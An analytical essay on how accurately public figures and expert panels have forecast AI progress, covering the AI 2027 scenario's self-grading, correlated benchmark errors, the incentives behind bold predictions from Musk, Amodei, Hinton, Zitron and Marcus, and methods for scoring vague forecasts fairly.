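Todd was grading his own forecasts, as well as the argument of an article that critics had attacked. Some of the forecasts in that article were informal, and he judged about three to be on track and three or four too slow. A hostile grader might have counted differently. Most of the comparison doesn't depend on that judgement, though, because the Forecasting Research Institute wrote the LEAP questions and anyone can look up a FrontierMath score. Readers did find a mistake in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which the institute corrected, but it concerned a question about how other people would judge the outcome, and Todd mostly compares forecasts of measured numbers. His headline that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore solid for test scores, mathematics and revenue, but it does not extend to jobs or GDP.

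### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a period-by-period story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. It became one of the best-known AI forecasts, and many people took the title as a prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2027.

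AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode. A median forecast is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, and for AI the two can be years apart. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. This person's best single guess is 2027, even though they think it has an 80% chance of being wrong.

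When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), published by their organisation, the AI Futures Project. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that the median had moved later by publication. Newspapers then compared the old mode (the most likely year) with newer estimates of other kinds and reported that the team had postponed their predicted date for the end of humanity.

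This distinction could easily serve as an excuse, since an author can get attention with a dramatic date and then point to the median when the date passes. Kokotajlo stated the 2028 median when *AI 2027* was published, so the distinction was not invented afterwards. Still, the AI Futures Project admits that it did not report its medians very prominently, and the title *AI 2027* gives readers little reason to look for them.

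AI 2027 described only the most likely of many possible scenarios, so it can't be graded as simply right or wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, instead measured how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. When Lifland and Kokotajlo combined all the numerical predictions for 2025, they found that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

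That number depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions by category, which gave 58% to 66%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power and they didn't want one subject to count for so much. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Progress in coding ability was either on pace (1.04 times the predicted rate) or well behind (0.66 times), depending on whether one uses a corrected curve or the faulty one in the original graph. The scenario was clearly too fast on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the actual score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion for the leading company.

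Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the figure had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. They had dropped some old predictions from the calculation. Dropping the SWE-bench miss probably raised the figure, but they also dropped forecasts of computing power, which had been mostly on pace. They listed failures too. China has not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as it does in the scenario, and a survey they had chosen to measure public interest in AI showed no progress. Revenue had grown well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

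Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecasts in both directions. During 2025, as events fell behind their AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI went from 2028 to the end of 2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Then, in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that most of the speed-up came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. METR's estimate is rough (anything from 1.3 to three times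 the old rate is plausible), but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027.

Their scenario has therefore been more accurate than most forecasts of 2025, and their later retreat from it looks like a mistake. However, it is a single scenario that became famous, and they graded it themselves, although they published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction. Nobody has graded the forgotten scenarios from the same year.

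### Did the bold forecasters know something?

When the consensus is badly wrong, a forecast that looks unlikely may be a good bet, and the forecaster may be using better evidence.

On FrontierMath, for example, the AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Eight months later, with much more evidence available, Todd forecast 32% for a year beyond that date, and even this was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. The AI Digest forecast was bold by the panel's standards, and it was almost exactly right. It was also the median of hundreds of people's forecasts, so one person's lucky guess can't explain it. The respondents followed AI closely and seem to have understood something about the speed of progress that many credentialed experts had not.

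They may also just have been enthusiasts. Imagine two kinds of bold forecaster. One is informed and correctly judges 80% of the time whether progress on a given question will be faster or slower than the consensus. The other says "faster" every time. On five questions where progress does turn out faster, the enthusiast gets all five right, while the informed forecaster has only a 33% chance of doing so (0.8⁵, treating the questions as independent). A perfect record in such a period is three times as likely to come from an enthusiast. (The 80% is invented, but any figure below 100% gives an advantage to the enthusiast.)

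Questions on which "faster" was the wrong answer separate informed forecasters from indiscriminate enthusiasts, because informed forecasters would usually have avoided that answer. "Faster" was wrong about SWE-bench Verified, public concern and the effect on GDP. By that standard, Todd did well on the economy. The AI Digest's respondents did badly on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, but they also forecast far too little revenue, which an indiscriminate enthusiast would not have done.

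Sceptics should be judged by the same standard as enthusiasts. The consensus underestimated progress on test scores and mathematics, and a bold forecast of slow progress was even further off. A commentator who always predicted slower change would still have been right about jobs and public concern, but those successes would not prove insight any more than an enthusiast's success with mathematics does.

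### Four surprises or one?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, like four rolls of a die, the chance of all four happening under these forecasts would be about 1 in 32,000, a strong reason to distrust superforecasters on AI. Under the experts' forecasts, it would be about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

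The four results were not independent, because the same models take all the tests and one advance in training can raise every score at once. If the results were as closely linked as each group's probabilities allow, the chance of all four was the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% (1 in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6% (1 in 12) for the experts. The results then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1, which is some evidence, but ordinary luck could produce it. The truth lies somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

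Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. If the errors on *n* questions all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average tells us only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions would. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions are worth 1.9 independent ones, and 200 questions are worth 2.0. A forecaster who was right about FrontierMath, programming tests, coding tasks and revenue may have been right about one thing, which is that the faster trend of 2024 would continue. In the same way, a sceptic who missed on all four may have made one mistake.

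The last few years are strong evidence that the consensus underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, because different groups made this error in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and it was often large. They are much weaker evidence about which of the bold forecasters has skill. To judge that, we need questions that don't depend on the overall pace of AI, such as which company will lead or which benchmark will stall, and we need periods when progress disappoints. Forecasters who predicted slower progress in the right places during 2025, when the *AI 2027* team thought events were lagging, and faster progress in 2026 would have shown more skill than someone who always predicted rapid progress.

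Even real skill at forecasting a year or two ahead may not carry over to the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and the risks they saw for humanity by 2100. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists, which experts thought 9% likely and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will look better again, but mostly for the same reason they do now.

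## What have individual AI forecasters gained or lost?

Named forecasters, rather than panels, gain subscribers or face embarrassment for their predictions, which look very different from the panels' answers. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about what AI would do by the end of 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were wrong or mostly wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. Yet Todd, who scored an overlapping period, found that nearly everyone had underestimated it.

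Taylor, who collected notable predictions, points out that people who make them about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive soon. Small differences in timing also matter. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.36. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, McLau's deadline was nine months too early, while the median AI researcher's date of about 2054 was 28 years too late.

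### Company leaders

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has been giving dates for self-driving cars since 2013. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In April 2019 he said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". Tesla had none on the road in 2020. It opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and by November 2026 it was running driverless taxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Musk was right that Tesla would run driverless taxis, but his 2019 forecast was about six years too early and far too high on the number of cars.

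"I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time," Musk said in July 2023, while forecasting that Tesla's software would drive better than a human by the end of that year. The forecast was wrong. His misses are probably the best documented of any technology forecaster's, and newspapers still report each new date he predicts.

Tesla has borne some of the costs in court. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) reports that a jury found the company partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and ordered it to pay over $200 million. That verdict punished Tesla for a crash, so it is poor evidence of a penalty for forecasting. A case that Tesla settled in September 2026 is more relevant. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the judge had let the plaintiffs sue over Musk's public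 statements, including that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver.

That statement was about what the product could already do. When investors sued over Musk's timetable, a judge dismissed the case in 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that his statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Two rulings are limited evidence, but they suggest that a company leader runs less legal risk by saying "next year" than by saying "now". Buyers have also found it hard to sue together. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order allowing class actions by Tesla customers in California, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports, and few people will sue on their own over the price of software.

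Musk has made similar predictions about AI in general. In March 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor marks this "mostly false", because AI was better than people at some things and much worse at others. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it was wrong, but Musk did not accept. In 2025 Musk predicted digital superintelligence that year, and added, "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure."

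#### Ninety percent of which code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that in three to six months, or by September 2025, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, marks the prediction as missed. Taylor calls it false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines of code is a poor measure of who did the work. Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

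Much of the dispute is about which code to count. Suppose a team adds 10,000 lines to its product in a month, of which AI wrote 6,000, and also has AI write 30,000 lines of throwaway scripts for tests and charts. AI wrote 60% of the code the team kept but 90% of all its code. If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong. If he meant code at companies like his own, he was wrong or nearly right depending on whether we count the scripts. He had not said which he meant, and people who heard "the code" could reasonably have taken it to mean everybody's.

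Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more cautious. He wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed too. But a forecast that something "may" happen can't strictly miss, and programmers did start handing whole tasks to AI agents in 2025. There is less support for his stronger claim, about the output of companies. Todd notes that AI had still had no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026.

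#### A stake is not a reputation

A pundit with a reputation to build needs an audience that notices the forecast and, ideally, sees it come true. Company leaders can gain without either. If an investor puts in money, a customer signs a contract or an engineer takes a job because of a forecast, the company has the benefit before the deadline and keeps it if the forecast fails. We can add this to the inequality from the first section by writing *S* for whatever the forecaster gains before anyone knows the outcome:

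*S* + *pG* > (1 − *p*)*rL*

Under the old formula, nobody would make a prediction with a 10% chance of coming true if the audience remembered every miss and gave no credit for a hit. With a stake, the prediction is worth making as long as *S* is more than nine-tenths of the loss from a miss. Newsletter writers also have an *S*, in the form of early attention, but they can get it by predicting either triumph or disaster. A company's stake mostly rewards forecasts that make its own product look good, as with the stock analysts whose employers were selling the shares.

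Tesla, for example, has sold its "Full Self-Driving" software since 2016, at prices that reached $15,000 in 2022, though the cars still needed an attentive driver. Musk's predicted dates gave buyers a rough idea of when they would get what they had paid for. He may have believed every date, so this doesn't show that he gave them in order to sell the software. Nobody can say how much the AI forecasts were worth, either. Musk's AI company xAI raised $6 billion two months after his March 2024 prediction, and Anthropic raised $13 billion six months after Amodei's, but the investors could also look at the products and, in Anthropic's case, at fast-growing revenue.

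### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better" than them. He then said it might take ten years, but people usually leave that out when they quote him.

AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and that researchers expect a shortage to persist. Anyone who followed Hinton's advice would have stayed out of a field that was short of people.

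The site counts the forecast as a miss because AI did not displace radiologists. That is a fair test of the advice, but Hinton's forecast was that AI would read scans better than radiologists. A hospital can employ more radiologists even if that happens, since they also talk to patients and other doctors and decide what to do next. The forecast still fails on this narrower reading, because in 2021 AI had matched radiologists on some tasks but was not better across the board. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

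He waited almost nine years to say so, and it seems to have done him no harm. Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, both for his research on neural networks. His bad guess about hospitals doesn't affect the value of that work. When he left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI, the warning made news around the world. He also gave up a forecast that had been too cautious. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and said, "Obviously, I no longer think that." Hardly anybody quotes that forecast against him.

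### Two former OpenAI researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo was little known outside online forums when he posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI, on LessWrong in August 2021. He expected chatbots in 2022 that were "fun to talk to but erratic", and soon afterwards models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Other advances came sooner than he expected. He predicted that AI would match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already in the top tenth of players in an online league in late 2022.

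The post's early hits became a credential. The *AI 2027* website introduced Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher whose previous predictions had held up well. The new scenario also reached people the 2021 post never had, including Vice-President J. D. Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. This looks like Levitt's point about forecasters repeating their own hits, except that the whole 2021 post is still online, including its misses, so anybody can grade it.

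Kokotajlo also expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. The expected loss was not a penalty for bold predictions, and OpenAI later said that it would not take back departing employees' shares.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its best-known line is "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". He then started an investment fund with the same name. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

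Aschenbrenner turned a bold forecast into money more directly than any other forecaster discussed here, and he did so before it could prove right or wrong. But his fund is a separate bet from the forecast. To make money, it only needed other investors to be underestimating the demand for chips, electricity and data centres. The fund could do very well without human-level AI in 2027, and it could lose money even if human-level AI arrived on time, if investors had already paid too much for the shares. Investors also have a reason to be bold apart from reputation, because being right earns them no profit when the market already agrees.

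### Ed Zitron

Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes about AI. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reprints part of a *WIRED* profile that credits him with more than 80,000 newsletter subscribers, a podcast that has reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows, and a book due the following year. His paid newsletter costs $70 a year, according to *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026), so if 1% of those subscribers paid, they would bring in about $56,000 a year. When *WIRED* asked whether his attacks on the AI industry had cost his firm any business, he said no.

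Ed Zitron's standing seems to have risen while his predictions were failing. In November 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, had him on its podcast. The introduction to Bateman and Zitron (2025), *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, credits him with being among the first to call AI a bubble and describes his work on AI finances as essential reading even for critics. Two months later, Rose (2026), *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, described him as no longer the outsider he once was.

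The fullest review of his record is by Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Besides the remark about Meta, some of the clearest misses are these:

- Zitron called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline.
- He said that no price as high as $10 billion was plausible for Cursor, a company that makes coding software. It sold for $60 billion in 2026.
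- Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". It hadn't popped by then, and a later crash would not make that forecast a hit.

He had also written in the summer of 2024 that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* quotes that line and gives him more credit than Luu does. It describes his original case, that AI companies would run out of money unless their products improved a lot, as reasonable in 2024. The products then improved a lot, but he kept the same conclusion, and by 2026 he was relying much more on accusations of fraud.

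Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying good or bad ones, then read the linked posts and dropped the claims that nobody could check. This is better than collecting only his worst mistakes, but the sample isn't random, and Luu finds Zitron's reasoning exasperating and expects the review to contain errors. Luu defended Zitron on one point. A Reddit user had marked him wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but he had said it would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, but Luu left the prediction out of the scoring because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

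That decision can greatly affect the score. Suppose a commentator makes 100 predictions with complete certainty, of which ten are bold and turn out wrong, and 90 are so safe that they all come true. The commentator's Brier score would be 0.10, far better than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%, even though every prediction that anyone cared about was wrong.

#### What his readers remember

Luu read long online arguments about Zitron and found that people mostly cite him as someone who has looked at the numbers. But the journalist Timothy B. Lee examined a spreadsheet Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's revenue and found that it counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. Few readers will open the spreadsheet. A confident manner may make checking seem unnecessary, as in the experiments where people could pay to check an adviser.

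When somebody does point out one of Zitron's misses, some defenders say he never made the claim. Others say the critic hasn't dealt with his other arguments, or that enthusiasts have been wrong too. Luu also heard from readers who believe that AI models haven't improved since 2023 or 2024, so they see no miss. The popular reply that he is "just early" is Tetlock's "only the timing was off" defense. In November 2026 Zitron (2026) complained in *Premium* that people who call a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. He has a point, because a bubble can exist for years before it bursts, but that doesn't excuse a forecast that named a specific quarter.

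The writer Nick Heer, whom Tsai quotes, thinks many people remember something milder than what Zitron wrote. A reader who remembers Zitron only as "that man who worries about AI spending" credits him with a sensible position that plenty of financial experts share. So people can forget a failed prediction even when the forecaster stays famous for the subject.

Zitron now gives fewer dates. Luu quotes him as saying, "I've realized now that it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and found that most of his later predictions either can't be checked or haven't come due. Madey and Gilovich's experiments suggest that leaving out dates will help him, whatever his reasons for doing it, because people notice undated predictions mainly when they come true.

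Longreads (2025) wrote that Zitron offers readers "the seductive promise of some great comeuppance" for the industry. If readers are paying for that promise, they may be willing to wait when the comeuppance is late. Luu compares him with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s and said in 2015 that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

### Gary Marcus

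Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised the methods behind today's AI for years, and his record is better than Zitron's. Of the 12 predictions Taylor assessed, the only fully correct one was Marcus's. He bet that no single AI system would be able to do more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of 2025. The tasks included understanding a new film or novel as well as a person does.

Marcus's own account of his record, in *A brief update*, focuses on his successes. He says that his December 2022 predictions of deaths linked to chatbots have come true more than once, and that the wave of AI-generated misinformation he expected has arrived. He adds that Disney drew on his work about AI copying protected images in its lawsuit over the problem. The prediction about deaths was clearly correct. The misinformation forecast is harder to grade because the result depends on how much misinformation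 counts as a wave.

The update lists only confirmations, so it can't serve as a track record. A full record would include the "pure fantasy" remark about Schmidt's mathematics forecast and *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay Marcus published in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. His critics quote the title as one of the worst predictions in the field. Marcus replies that the essay was about unreliability, which bigger models have not fixed. He describes its argument correctly, but readers took the title to mean that progress was about to stop, which did not happen.

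Marcus has also gained attention from officials. In May 2023 he testified about AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee, sitting beside Altman. A year earlier, soon after the essay appeared, Altman had written on Twitter, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", which many people took as a dig at Marcus. Enthusiasts still mock him, but there is little sign that this has hurt him with the journalists and politicians who want a critic's view.

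### People who publish their own misses

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, posted a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. They covered self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. Some give a year by which something will happen, and others give a year before which it won't. He doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

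He publishes his misses along with his other results. For instance, he thought that two American companies would have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second, Boeing, took until 2024. Publishing his misses hasn't visibly damaged him, and journalists often quote him as a voice of experience. But most of his AI predictions are sceptical "no earlier than" claims, which can only fail if progress is faster than he thinks, and many of those dates are still far off. People who expect to do badly are also less likely to start a scorecard. Taylor also publishes misses, on a smaller scale, and Taylor's own entry in the 2025 list reads "False; I underestimated LLM progress".

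A bet makes a missed forecast harder to forget, because the loser owes money. It can also show what the bettor believes, which a headline seldom does. Marcus's 2025 forecast used a list of ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage therefore needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The economist Tamay Besiroglu has bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for a top journal, at odds of three to one in Besiroglu's favour. He needs only a 25% chance to break even, so his bet requires much less confidence than Brundage's.

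Grading a forecast as a hit or a miss can hide the probability the forecaster gave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did, and AI Forecast Ledger gives Yudkowsky its only hit. But in early 2022 Yudkowsky had put the chance at more than 16% and Christiano at less than 8%, so neither had said it was likely. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for giving the result more than twice the probability Christiano did, but much less than "hit" suggests.

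People have been losing bets about AI since the 1960s. David Levy won his chess bet against McCarthy and Donald Michie, who later ran the poll on when human-level AI would arrive. Levy then helped offer a $5,000 prize for the first program to beat him, and lost to Deep Thought in 1989. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A grades on most of his exams before 2029. He wrote, "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf," after GPT-4 got an A on one of them within about three months.

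Losing a bet seems to do little harm to people who already have a reputation. The most famous example comes from outside AI. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next decade. They fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 and won a MacArthur Fellowship.

### Comparing the cases

| | Gain | Cost | Do people remember the misses? |
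|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Software sales and investment, share due to forecasts unknown | Lawsuits against Tesla, mockery | Yes, nearly all of them |
| Amodei | Attention, possible help with sales and funding | Bad grades on prediction lists | Yes, but he disputes that it was one |
| Altman | Attention, possible help with sales and funding | Bad grade on one list | Somewhat |
| Hinton | Little from this forecast | An admission nine years later | Yes, it is one of the best known |
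| Kokotajlo | Influence, a hearing from the vice-president | Press stories about moving dates | Less than the hits |
| Aschenbrenner | A fund of over $1.5 billion | None visible | Too early to say |
| Zitron | 80,000 subscribers, a book, interviews | Scathing reviews | By critics, much less by readers |
| Marcus | Senate testimony, a steady audience | Mockery | By critics |
| Brooks | A name for candour | None visible | He publishes them himself |

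The last column should give *r* from the inequality, but nobody has counted, so its entries are rough impressions. Even so, they don't fit the complaint that bold forecasters prosper because people forget their misses. Musk's and Hinton's misses are famous, but the loss from a remembered miss (*L*) was small for both because Hinton's reputation rests on his research and Musk's on companies that make cars and rockets. Aschenbrenner gained before his forecast's deadline, so forgotten misses can't explain his gain. Zitron fits the complaint best, though his readers seem to deny or soften his misses at least as often as they forget them.

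Careful writing about AI can also pay. Luu points to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes careful posts about AI, supports himself through sponsorships, and may well have a larger audience among programmers than Zitron does. Luu also recommends a sceptic who writes as whitequark and argues far more carefully than Zitron but has a much smaller following. We can't tell from these two cases whether, or how much, being careful limits a writer's audience.

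### The people missing from the list

Everyone in the table is there because they are famous, so the table can't show what a bold forecaster should expect. Suppose that 1,000 people start writing bold AI forecasts and 1,000 others start writing cautious ones. Ten of the bold writers reach 80,000 subscribers each and the other 990 get 50 each. Every cautious writer gets 900. The bold writers average about 850 subscribers, slightly fewer than the cautious ones, and 99% of them do far worse. But all ten of the famous writers are bold, and anyone who studied only them would conclude that boldness pays handsomely. (The numbers are invented, and real ones could favour either group.)

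A proper comparison group would have to include forecasters nobody has heard of. Researchers could collect every 2021 LessWrong post that gave a dated forecast about AI, including both Kokotajlo's scenario and those since forgotten, and do the same for newsletters and Twitter. For each author, they would record the size of the audience at the time and how far the forecast was from that day's Metaculus median. Five years later, they would look up each author's audience, job and, where possible, income. The most important authors to include would be those who had stopped writing, who are also the hardest to trace.

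Researchers could estimate the average gain from boldness by comparing bold authors with cautious ones who started with similar audiences. They could estimate *G* and *L* separately by comparing bold authors whose forecasts came true with those whose forecasts failed. Bold people may also be better at promoting themselves, so it would help to check whether the same author gains more followers after a bold post than after a cautious one.

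Company leaders need a different test, because they gain or lose through what investors and customers do. For a listed company such as Tesla, researchers could compare the share price just before and after a leader announces each new date, and again when the date passes without the product. If the price rose after the promise and did not fall after the miss, investors would be rewarding the forecast itself. Anthropic and OpenAI would be harder to study because their shares were not publicly traded when their leaders made these forecasts.

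## How can a public forecaster be scored fairly?

Grades for Ray Kurzweil's predictions ranged from 7% to 86%, partly because the graders chose different predictions and interpreted them differently. A fairer procedure would settle those choices before anyone looks at the results. The scorer collects all of a forecaster's predictions, fixes what each one means, assigns it a probability and applies a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Finally, the scorer compares the forecaster's score with those of a simple prediction rule and other forecasters on the same questions.

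Soon after *Expert Political Judgment* came out, Tetlock called for "systematically monitoring political punditry" in an interview with the New York radio station WNYC. He argued that we already monitor weather forecasters and, increasingly, stock analysts, so we should also monitor people who give opinions about going to war. He said that hedgehogs had made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years but were right less often overall than foxes. His example was Winston Churchill, who warned as early as 1933 that Britain could not coexist with Hitler. People tend to forget that Churchill also opposed self-government for India and once compared Gandhi to Hitler.

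### Collecting the claims

The scorer should start from everything a forecaster said, because starting from events turns up mostly correct forecasts. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) uses both methods. Its main archive extracts every checkable forecast, 14,035 in all, from 670 prediction threads on the technology forum Hacker News. Its front page starts from recent news and shows comments under the label "Predicted it". One of them, posted on 12 November 2026, said that Anthropic would probably go public that month, which it did a week later.

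A language model can help find the predictions to be scored. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* compares a person and a language model at finding the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The person found 33. The model listed 29, of which 23 were valid, including two the person missed. Of the 35 predictions they found between them, the person found 94% and the model 66%. One of the two the person missed was only implied, in a remark about political campaigns using AI to change opinions.

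Scorers also need a rule about goals. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts a 2016 remark by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as a failed prediction. He had said that "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years was to beat human-level performance at vision, hearing, language and general cognition. A goal isn't a forecast, and people often set goals they don't expect to meet. But if scorers ignore goals, a chief executive can get the publicity of a forecast without the risk of being marked wrong by saying "we aim to". Listing goals separately from forecasts seems the best compromise.

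### One vague claim, two verdicts

In 2016 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said that AI could "probably" automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, "either now or in the near future". The Archive lists this prediction as falsified, with a deadline of 2021. Ng's sentence contains no deadline, so the Archive must have supplied it.

A scorer has to settle at least three things. "Near future" needs a date. "Automate" could mean that a business can rely on AI without a person checking its work, or only that AI can do the task about as well as a person. "Any task" could mean every task or, given the word "probably", most of them.

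- *Strict reading.* By the end of 2021, businesses could rely on AI for almost any one-second mental task. This is a miss. AI could label photographs and transcribe speech by then, but the best language models still got common-sense questions wrong that any adult would answer instantly.
- *Generous reading.* By the end of 2026, AI can do most such tasks about as well as an ordinary person. This is a hit, since AI now handles speech, images and everyday questions at that level.

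Both are fair readings of what Ng said. If "probably" means 70%, his Brier score is 0.49 on the strict reading, much worse than the 0.25 he would get by guessing 50%, and 0.09 on the generous one, much better than guessing.

A scorer could leave out Ng's claim, but leaving out every vague claim would reward forecasters for being vague. It is better to have several people write down resolution criteria before they look at the evidence, then average the scores their criteria produce. If six out of ten chose the strict reading and four the generous one, Ng would score 0.33. If a forecaster's total changes a lot depending on which readings the scorer picks, the scorer should report the full range of totals.

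### Putting numbers on words

Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, proposed a chart that would tie words such as "probable" to numerical ranges. According to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, the proposal failed at the time, but US intelligence agencies have since adopted the idea. Tetlock says in *How much better can we get* that without such a chart, "some chance" can mean anything from 5% to 42%, and "risky" anything from 11% to 83%.

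Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, proposed a way to score famous commentators who won't give numerical probabilities. An ideologically balanced panel of readers would study a commentator's article and estimate the probability its author had in mind. The panel would publish its estimate and invite the commentator to correct it. Superforecasters would then give their own probabilities for the same question.

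One of Tetlock's examples was an essay in which Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets". The panel members read this as a probability of anywhere from 70% to 99%, and Tetlock used 85%. The superforecasters said 72%.

The range of the panel's readings matters more than the midpoint because it could double the penalty for the same sentence. If inflation did end up above target, Summers would score 0.49 at 70% and 0.98 at 99%. He also gave no date, which matters because US inflation stayed mostly below the Federal Reserve's target for about five more years and then went far above it.

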